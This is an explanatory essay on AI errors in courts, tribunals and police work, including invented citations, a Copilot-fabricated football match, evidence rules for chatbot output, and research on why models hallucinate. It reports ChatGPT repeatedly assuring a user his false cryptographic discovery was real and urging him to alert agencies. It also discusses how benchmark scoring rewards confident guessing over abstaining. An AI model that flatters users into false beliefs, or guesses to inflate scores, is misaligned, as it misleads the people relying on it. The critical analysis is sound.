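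Stevens also objected to the suggestion in a Google AI summary that complaints frequently overturn insurers' decisions and that persistence could succeed in up to 80 or 90% of cases. She called this misleading because complaints that escalate are often complex and stressful, and the policyholder does not always win. The false figure could do more damage than a badly written letter, because someone who expects to win nine times out of ten may turn down a fair offer or spend months on a claim that the policy plainly excludes.

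Some of the complaints that reach Stevens's office are 300 pages long. She would rather have a clear account of what went wrong than pages of legislation and case law, and the Tenancy Tribunal also values concise material. Australia's financial complaints authority has noticed more AI use too, and accepts that it helps some people explain their concerns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. One insurer, Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI over AI-assisted filings.

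### The West Ham match

In autumn 2025, police in Birmingham treated an AI answer as fact. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November. West Midlands Police had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" against the visitors, and expected protests over the war in Gaza. At first, the force still planned for Maccabi's fans to attend.

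The force changed its position after looking into the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 1 October its officers spoke to Dutch police by video. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told them. Cooke found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that nobody had recorded the call and that the officer who took notes had put them into an email and thrown the originals away.

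The decision about the fans lay with Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which the city council convenes to advise on large events. Its chair asked the police on 9 October for a clearer rationale, and a commander replied the next day with a letter describing attacks on Muslim communities in Amsterdam and people thrown into the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinize policing, traces some of the letter's questionable information to an AI search.

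The group decided on 16 October to exclude Maccabi's fans. The prime minister called this "the wrong decision", and the group agreed to reconsider on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for written information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

The police report for that meeting stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had played no such match. Someone in the force had searched with Copilot, and a member of the force later described the result to Cooke's inspectors as "an AI hallucination". The report also gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000. Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The ban on Maccabi's fans remained in place.

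The West Ham match first appeared in the police paper a week after the group had decided on the ban, so Copilot's error could only have helped to keep the ban in place. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* overstates the error's role by putting it "behind" the ban. The claims about Amsterdam matter more, because the committee calls the force's view of the violence there the "tipping point". Some of those claims came from Copilot and reached the chair before 16 October. But Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group that day, and the commanders also had real intelligence about the danger in Birmingham.

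Nobody in the force properly checked the paper. Some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing it. Cooke blames confirmation bias. The police had come to see Maccabi's fans as unusually dangerous and so gave claims about their violence too little scrutiny. The advisory group also did little to challenge the police, although official Dutch reports on Amsterdam were available. A football result is about as quick to check as a citation, and West Ham could presumably have confirmed that they had never played the match.

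By December, MPs knew the match was fictitious. On 1 December they asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, how it had got into the paper. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he returned and told them, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" for earlier matches.

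Guildford admitted in a letter to the committee on 12 January that the match had come from Copilot. He offered a "profound apology" and said he had honestly held his earlier belief, according to *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but saw "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Whoever used Copilot had done so without authorization, and nobody had told Guildford before he gave evidence, although others in the force knew by 6 January and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before that.

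The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in Guildford. He stepped down that month and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating him, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

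### Reports on the use of force

In November 2025, US judge Sara Ellis issued a 223-page opinion about how immigration agents had treated protesters in the Chicago area. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, drew attention to a two-sentence footnote. Ellis had watched body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence of description and several images, then asked it for a narrative for a use-of-force report that the agent was supposed to write from memory. She wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate.

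American courts judge whether force was justified largely from the perspective of the officer at the time, so they need to know what the officer saw and believed and why he acted. ChatGPT had only the agent's sentence and pictures, and could only fill the gaps with what usually appears in such reports. Ian Adams, a criminologist who sits on a task force on AI in criminal justice, told Lauer that this amounted to "begging it to make up facts".

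As in *R v Gibson*, an assistant produced the wording of a witness's account, though the officer in *Gibson* had given Copilot the victim's interview. Products designed for police reports mostly use body-camera audio, because their makers do not think software interprets images well enough.

Ellis described one agent on video and did not establish how many others did the same. She had found discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage, and AI may explain only some of them, since officers also wrote inaccurate reports before ChatGPT. The Department of Homeland Security, which employs the agents, did not respond to Lauer's questions. Utah and California have begun to require labels on police reports written with AI. A label would give a court reason to examine such a report more closely, but only the officer could provide the recollections missing from it.

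### When members of the public go to the authorities

Members of the public have also taken a chatbot's conclusions to the authorities. The best-known example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose story The New York Times reported in August 2025. Over three weeks of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical method that could break the encryption protecting the internet. At its urging, he sent warnings to government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. ChatGPT had repeatedly assured him that the discovery was real when he asked. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described the work to Google's Gemini, which told him it was very unlikely to be true.

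Brooks used ChatGPT's verdict as an independent finding, although it came from the same conversation that had produced the theory. A security agency can check such a warning by asking for a working demonstration, but a police officer given a chatbot's analysis of a neighbour's behaviour has no test that simple, and would have to set the analysis aside and investigate the facts.

Other people rely on a chatbot's answer to decide how to deal with police or prosecutors. In Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn’t face charges. Then came the arrest warrant*, New Jersey defence lawyer Mary Warner describes a man who found a stranger's phone in a bar and tried to send himself money from it. The transfers failed, and ChatGPT told him that without a loss there was no victim and he would not be prosecuted. By the time he came to her office, there was a warrant for his arrest.

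A chatbot told another of Warner's clients that she could not escape a drink-driving charge, but Warner found inconsistencies in the police reports and got the charge reduced to reckless driving. AI had missed the inconsistencies when Warner ran the same reports through it. These are a lawyer's stories about her own successes, and people whom a chatbot advised well have less reason to visit a lawyer. But they show how a wrong answer can hurt someone even if no official reads it.

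### Who checked, and who paid

In the property tribunals, an opponent usually had a reason to look for mistakes and the judge could look up the law, so the mistakes generally came to light before they could decide the case. The party who relied on them lost the argument and sometimes money. The mistakes still led to wasted work. Property Brokers had to pay for its defence before it knew that the claim was worth $80, and a private landlord with one flat might have settled out of fear.

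West Midlands Police presented its paper to a group that was used to trusting it. Maccabi's fans, who had the strongest reason to dispute the claims, were not in the group. The police had also not directly consulted Birmingham's Jewish community, where some people might have questioned their description of the fans, before recommending the ban. The Sunday Times, MPs and Cooke's inspectors did most of the checking afterwards. The people who had relied on the false claims eventually faced consequences, but the supporters had already missed the match and many Jewish residents felt that the police had let them down.

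The Chicago reports mainly endangered the people on whom agents had used force, because an official account can determine whether anyone believes them. Ellis could test those accounts only because cameras had recorded the same events. In an insurance appeal, the policyholder can check the draft first, because they have the policy and know what happened. The insurer will check it next but has no duty to repair a weak argument, and a policyholder who has left out a crucial document may receive a second refusal.

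## Can a chatbot's answer count as evidence?

Unlike the tribunal that received the Geismayrs' Copilot list, a court with formal rules of evidence first decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the court will consider it at all, and then decides how much it proves. The examples here mostly come from the US Federal Rules of Evidence. State courts and other countries have their own rules, but many address similar questions.

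The rules of evidence govern how facts are proved. Judges read the law for themselves, so a chatbot's answer about it can at best point them to a statute or ruling. If a chatbot drafts a statement and a witness adopts it, it becomes the witness's own statement. The rules matter most when someone offers a chatbot's conclusion as a finding, or the chat itself as a record.

### The hurdles

Suppose a tenant sues over damp and offers as evidence a printout in which an AI assistant concludes from a photograph of the wall that a pipe is leaking.

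The printout must be relevant, meaning it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This test is easy to meet, but whether the printout meets it depends on what the tenant wants to prove. If she emailed it to her landlord in March and he now denies knowing about the damp, the printout is relevant to whether he knew, even if the assistant was wrong about the pipe.

She must also show that the printout is authentic. Under Rule 901 she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what she says it is. Her testimony that she asked the question and printed the reply would often be enough. A screenshot would be easier to dispute than a full export of the conversation from her account, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it.

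An opponent needs more than a bare allegation of forgery. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the Canadian defence lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes guidance that judges should not accept such a claim just because the technology to fake evidence exists. In the United States, a working draft of Rule 901(c) would require the challenger to produce evidence of fabrication first. The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI, so it would not apply to a screenshot of a chatbot's reply that someone had retyped by hand.

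Proving that an assistant wrote an answer doesn't prove that the answer is correct, for example that a pipe is leaking. The two are easy to confuse because one provision of Rule 901, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that it "produces an accurate result". Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules, discusses a recent example in a memorandum (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A woman whose mail was disappearing hid an Apple AirTag in an envelope addressed to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. She had tested the device by mailing it to her brother but could not explain how it worked. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that her testimony was enough for authentication. Capra thinks it was enough only because the standard is so low, and he worries that courts will apply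 the same standard to machine learning.

The next possible objection is hearsay, which is a statement that a person made outside the hearing and that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Somewhat oddly, a note from an absent plumber could then be excluded as hearsay while a tenant's chatbot printout would probably not be, even though the tenant is even less likely to find a witness who can explain the printout.

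The tenant's prompts differ from the assistant's answers as evidence because a person wrote them. If she typed that the wall had been wet since January, she generally can't use the printout to prove it, but the landlord can use her words against her. Her description also doesn't become independent evidence when the assistant repeats it.

Reliability is the last requirement, and the one the printout would probably fail. A human surveyor who gave the same opinion would be an expert witness under Rule 702. The tenant would have to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to this wall. When an expert uses AI, judges can apply that test to the AI as well. In a Delaware patent case, a court excluded a damages expert's opinions partly because he could not explain how a software tool had scored the patents.

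The prompt is also part of the method. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the injured parties' lawyers said that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of a defence expert's report. One of his prompts asked it to show how his client, the manufacturer 3M, was "0% at fault", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. A prompt like that sets the conclusion in advance, however good the model is.

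### Two judges who tried Copilot

In *Matter of Weber*, a trust beneficiary in New York accused the trustee of keeping a property in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned by selling it in 2004 and putting $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund. Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Copilot. At the hearing he could not remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked.

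Judge Jonathan Schopf then typed a version of the question into Copilot on a court computer, according to the October 2024 opinion published by New York Courts. Copilot returned $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's figure. The same question on two more court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

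The three answers are within about 0.3% of one another. That would be close enough for a rough cross-check if they were near the correct figure, but Schopf did not report one, so his test doesn't show whether they were. It does show that Copilot, unlike a spreadsheet, can return different results from the same input. Nobody could repeat Ranson's check because he had not kept his prompt, and that seems a better reason to give it no weight than the spread between the three answers.

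Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It answered "[y]ou bet" but added that experts should verify its calculations before anyone used them in court. He took this to mean that its developers recognized the need for human supervision. Microsoft's documentation would have been better evidence of what they thought, because a chatbot's description of its own reliability is just another generated answer, as Schwartz's questions about *Varghese* had already shown.

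Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing, where a New York court decides whether experts in the field generally accept a method. Ranson had insisted that experts in the field accept Copilot but could not name a publication that said so. Schopf contrasted this with DNA software that New York's highest court had allowed after testimony about its mathematics and peer-reviewed studies. The ruling on AI did not decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's estimate for other reasons. For example, the estimate started in 2004, four years before the trust owned the property, and left out the $485,000 from the property's actual sale.

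The English judge in *Victoria Place Flats* was trying to find out where Assethold's reliance on *Qdime* came from. Using an Android device, he asked Copilot, without a question mark, whether there was case law that a landlord keeps the right to insure after leaseholders take over management. Copilot cited a Court of Appeal ruling in *Qdime* that does not exist, with a citation that belongs to a case about the care of children. When he added a question mark, Copilot cited the real tribunal decision.

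On a desktop computer, the version without a question mark produced the real decision, but the same words typed again later produced a second invented one. Repeating the question with the question mark also failed to bring back the real decision, so the later attempts do not support the conclusion that the question mark made the difference. The judge thought the answers changed because the algorithm was learning. Random choice of tokens, or different search results, would explain the changes just as well without any learning between attempts.

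The citations changed, but every Copilot answer that Nearly Legal reproduces contains the same legal error, that *Qdime* preserved the landlord's right. Repeating the question is therefore a poor substitute for checking the source, because consistent answers could make someone more confident in a false claim. The test supported the judge's suspicion about where the argument came from, because it showed that an ordinary question to Copilot could produce it. But it doesn't prove that Assethold's representative had asked such a question, and the judge also had the unchecked citations as grounds for suspicion.

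Neither judge measured an error rate, which would take many runs under recorded conditions. A judge who runs a test alone also creates a problem of fairness, because the parties can't question how it was done unless they hear about it before the decision. A few minutes with Copilot is a sensible enough way to find out whether a claim needs checking. The judge in *Victoria Place Flats* afterwards looked up the citations, which was the essential step.

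### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts set a low bar for authenticating evidence and a higher one for expert testimony, which leaves a gap. If nobody calls an expert, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, so a party might offer an AI system's conclusion through a witness who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button". Capra's memorandum mentions a man who sued the St. Louis police after officers with no training in facial recognition software arrested and jailed him, largely because of a false match. His lawsuit concerned the arrest rather than trial evidence, but a party could show a jury a match with equally little explanation.

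The committee proposed Rule 707 in May 2025 to close the gap. The original wording, reprinted by the Drug and Device Law blogger Bexis (2025), applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if Rule 702 would cover the same opinion from a witness.

Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. The US Department of Justice opposed the rule altogether, arguing that existing rules already deal with AI evidence and that the new one was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that the proposal starts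 from a mistake, because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion.

That last point describes AI output accurately but does little to answer the committee. A jury may treat a machine's conclusion about the cause of an explosion much as it would treat an engineer's, whatever the law calls it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes roughly this case for the rule. Capra adds that it would be odd to require proof that an AI tool is reliable when an expert relies on it, but not when there is no expert.

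Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicts that a rule explaining how to get AI evidence admitted without an expert would encourage people to try, leading to more unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises the related problem of how the other side could test such evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

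In May 2026 the committee produced a revised draft that takes up several of these complaints. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The party offering the evidence would have to establish four things:

1. The evidence will help the judge or jury.
2. It is based on "sufficient facts or data".
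3. It comes from "reliable principles and methods".
4. It reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. A draft note suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

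The same note lists what a judge would usually consider, and the tenant's printout would do badly on most of those points. She would need evidence that the system had been validated in circumstances like hers, so a high score on a general test of knowledge would not be enough. The judge would also consider whether anyone could reproduce or audit the output and whether outsiders had evaluated the system. Hiring an expert to establish all this would probably cost more than hiring a surveyor to inspect the wall.

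Rule 707 would not apply to a printout offered only to show what the assistant wrote, because proving that requires no expertise. It would also have no direct effect in state courts or in the tribunals that hear most disputes over rent and repairs.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment, and in June the body above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Any version was more than three years away at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether it needed the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

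Waiting for a new rule does harm if judges are already admitting AI conclusions with little supporting proof, as some litigators say. But judges can still exclude unreliable material under the existing rules. In a New York drug-trafficking case, a court refused to admit spreadsheets of decrypted messages because the government had only a vague certificate about how they were made. Capra suspects that the court stretched the authenticity rule to exclude them. If so, the case supports his view that the rules have a gap, but it also supports the Justice Department's view that judges can manage without a new one.

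### Asking a model what words mean

Judges routinely look up words in dictionaries without calling a witness, and some have begun to ask language models too. The hurdles above don't apply to this use because the answer helps the judge interpret language and is not evidence of a fact.

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, brought the idea to prominence in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). A landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's garden, and a child was hurt on it. The landscaper's insurance covered "landscaping". The court ruled for the insurer on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately about the word. Dictionaries had not settled its meaning for him, and his instinct was that the work wasn't landscaping. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, and both said yes.

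Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, while a few editors choose what goes into a dictionary. He added that models can take context into account and cost far less than a survey of how people use a word. He acknowledged that they hallucinate, that they may miss the speech of people who write little online, and that lawyers could try different prompts and models until they got the answer they wanted. He wanted judges to use models alongside dictionaries and to report what they had asked.

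Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon* later that year. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the court had to decide whether the robber had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would lengthen his sentence. Dictionaries define the two words but not the phrase, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant. The answers varied in wording but shared a core meaning of limiting someone's movement through physical force, contact or some device. He found the variation reassuring, since people asked for a definition would also phrase it differently.

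That comparison holds only if a model's answers vary the way people's do. Ten replies from one model are ten samples from the same system. Thirty replies to one wording of a question also don't show how the model would have answered a different wording.

Later studies tested how well models identify ordinary meaning, and the results were poor. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion about what a legal text covered. The models' answers had only a weak to moderate correlation with people's judgments. The law professor Jonathan Choi also found in 2025 that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the way the researcher extracted an answer from it. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these studies, so the size of the effect may have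 changed. But anyone relying on a model for ordinary meaning now has to show that its answer stays the same when the question is reworded and matches how people use the term, and Newsom's experiments were not designed to show either.

*Ross v. United States* (2025) concerned common knowledge rather than the meaning of words. A woman had left her dog in a car on a hot day in Washington, D.C., and the local appeals court overturned her conviction for animal cruelty because the evidence was insufficient. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought it was common knowledge that such heat would harm a dog, and noted that ChatGPT agreed when he described the conditions. ChatGPT gave a much less definite answer about an older case involving a dog left out in the cold. Another judge, John Howard, wrote separately that courts need to be careful about AI's reliability and bias, and about security and privacy.

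Deahl was probably right about the heat, but ChatGPT's answer is weak support for calling it common knowledge, because a model can also answer organic chemistry questions that most jurors can't. A court needs some evidence of what ordinary people know.

### The chat as a record

A chat is stronger evidence when it is used to prove what was said in it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and Air Canada refused.

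In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal used Moffatt's screenshot to establish what the airline's chatbot had told him, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. There was little reason to doubt the screenshot, because an Air Canada representative had already admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words". Moffatt did not need to prove that the chatbot's answer was right, because his claim depended on it being wrong.

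The Air Canada case helps people who rely on what a company's own chatbot tells them about the company. It is much less helpful to someone who asks ChatGPT about the airline's fares, because the answer did not come from the airline. A screenshot of the chat would prove only that the user had received bad information from another company's product.

When someone offers part of a chat as evidence, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets the other side introduce the remaining parts if fairness requires it, which may include the prompts. The user may have no choice about producing them, as in Bradley Heppner's case.

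Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. When the FBI arrested him in November 2025, it seized devices and papers at his home, including about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. His lawyers said the government could not read these documents because attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected them. The privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

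Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner in February 2026. He explained in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of privilege. The chats were also not confidential, because the privacy policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude, allowed it to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, so he could not treat it as their agent, and sending them the results afterwards did not make those results privileged. The work product claim failed for a similar reason, since the lawyers had neither requested the documents nor put their own strategy into them.

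Rakoff called it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice. To show that Claude disclaims giving such advice, he cited a reply that prosecutors got by asking it. This is a better use of a chatbot's statements about itself than Schopf's, because a disclaimer matters for what the user learns from it, even if the model has no insight into itself. But that reply went to prosecutors, and Rakoff did not say in his opinion that Heppner ever received one like it.

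The part of the opinion about confidentiality could have the widest effect. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask what would happen to a defendant who needs an AI translator to communicate with a lawyer. They also fear it will discourage people from using tools that make legal help easier to get. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff on privilege, arguing that users converse with a chatbot but not with a word processor.

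A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan ruled differently in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, treating a self-represented litigant's work with ChatGPT as protected work product. The two rulings can be partly reconciled because Heppner had lawyers but used Claude without them, while a person with no lawyer has to do the preparation that the work-product doctrine exists to protect. But Rakoff also rejected an earlier New York ruling that had extended the protection to a party's own material, so the courts disagree about the principle.

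The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that *Heppner* leaves open what happens when a lawyer uses AI, when a client uses it on a lawyer's instructions, or when the tool is not public and has stricter privacy terms. Rakoff suggested that instructions from a lawyer might have changed the result. For now, people who tell a public chatbot about the weak points in their case can't count on keeping what they typed from the other side.

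## Why do models still invent sources?

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a court ruling that a landlord must fix a leaking pipe, and the assistant does not search the web. Many surnames are about equally likely at the start of the citation, and the software picks one. The model then fills in the rest token by token. Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the parts usually fit together. For example, an abbreviation for California reports makes it likely that the court named in brackets will be a California one.

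### Patterns and arbitrary facts

Citations follow a standard format, but no pattern determines which page a particular ruling starts on, so a model can reliably give the right page number only if it appeared in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their explanation of invented facts on this difference. Their main example is birthdays. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

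The argument starts with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, which is an easier task than writing. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must also write false statements, at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes. No sorter can do well on the birthdays of obscure people, because a wrong date looks just like a right one.

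To estimate how often this happens, they borrow a method from Alan Turing. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text indicates how much the text missed. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. This first stage of training encourages calibration. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

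Court rulings probably resemble birthdays more than statutes do, since most rulings get few mentions, while lawyers quote the same section of a statute again and again. That would fit *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), in which 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws.

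Newer models also cite more obscure cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which other documents had cited a median of more than 500 times. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. A less famous case may suit the user's dispute better, but the model has probably seen less text about it.

Models learn a lot of real case law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only a case's citation and five possible holdings, the legal points the court might have decided. The strongest models picked the right one about three times in four. An invented citation may therefore appear among several real ones, and a user who finds that the first two exist may stop checking.

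### Asking the model to confirm a citation

Asking the model whether the case is real only produces more generated text, as it did for Schwartz. The invented citation is also now part of the conversation, and the model may treat it as established. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) found more unsupported claims later in conversations, as early errors carried over into later answers. Asking again in a new conversation is a slightly better test because details that change between answers are probably invented, but consistent answers prove little.

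Liu and colleagues measured how well a model can spot false citations from memory. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false case summaries that models had written, and asked GPT-5 to find the errors. Without any way to look up cases, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors, and only 36.9% of the passages it flagged were wrong. With a legal database and web search, it found 84.4%. A model's own inventions may be harder for it to catch than planted errors, since it wrote them because they looked likely.

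One American lawyer relied on this kind of check after a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000. An assistant that opens the ruling and links to the relevant paragraph is more useful because the user can read the original text.

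### Why guessing pays

After the first stage of training, developers could train a model to abstain, or answer "I don't know", when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, compared with zero for abstaining. If two models differ only in that one guesses where the other abstains, the one that guesses will score higher. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose that one.

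Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank that answer below a fairly good one with invented details.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

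*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of 0.8.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, threshold of 0.9 |
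|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

They want developers to add such thresholds to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little if every other test still rewarded guessing. Developers can also directly reward models during training for declining to answer when they are unsure.

The arithmetic shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how many invented citations result. The remedy works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. The penalty is also the same for every error, though a wrong page number does much less harm than an invented ruling. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and consider it impractical to match penalties to the real harm in every use.

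Demir's main experiment shows how often models answer a legal question when they should abstain. Each item contains a passage from a ruling that cites a case, and the model must choose the holding for which the court cited it. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of 5,314 items and added an option to answer that none of the holdings fit. Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Several were small, cheap models, and those with a reasoning setting ran with it set low, so the strongest models may do better.

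Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious one chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered items. But it abstained on 26% of the items that did have a right answer, while no ordinary model abstained on more than 8%. A tool that cautious would withhold many correct answers from people who have no lawyer to ask.

### What search fixes

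Searching the web or a legal database helps because copying a case name from a document is much easier than recalling it, and because the document may be newer than the model's training text.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much web and case-law search helps models answer legal questions. Practising lawyers wrote 413 questions about US law and listed what a correct answer to each had to contain. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and its sources checked out. With search, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions right, compared with 8.7% without it.

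In 4.3% of all runs with search, the answer met every legal requirement but failed because a cited link was invalid or led to something else. Other answers may have had both bad links and legal errors, so the total share with bad links could be higher. But most failures involved missing or wrong law.

Even a real source may not support the claim. In Demir's count from Charlotin's database, 933 of 2,203 court matters involved a real authority cited for a point it did not support. The problem is not new: Charlotin lists seven misrepresented cases in *Mata* alongside the ten fabricated ones. Fan and colleagues found that models often cite an appropriate source and then add details it does not contain. In their test, which also covered medicine, research and coding, about 30% of the claims from the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, were unsupported even with web search, and about 60% without it.

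False quotations can arise in the same way. A model generates the words inside quotation marks just as it generates a paraphrase, so it may replace the court's phrase with a more likely one. The quotation is then false even if it means almost the same thing as the original.

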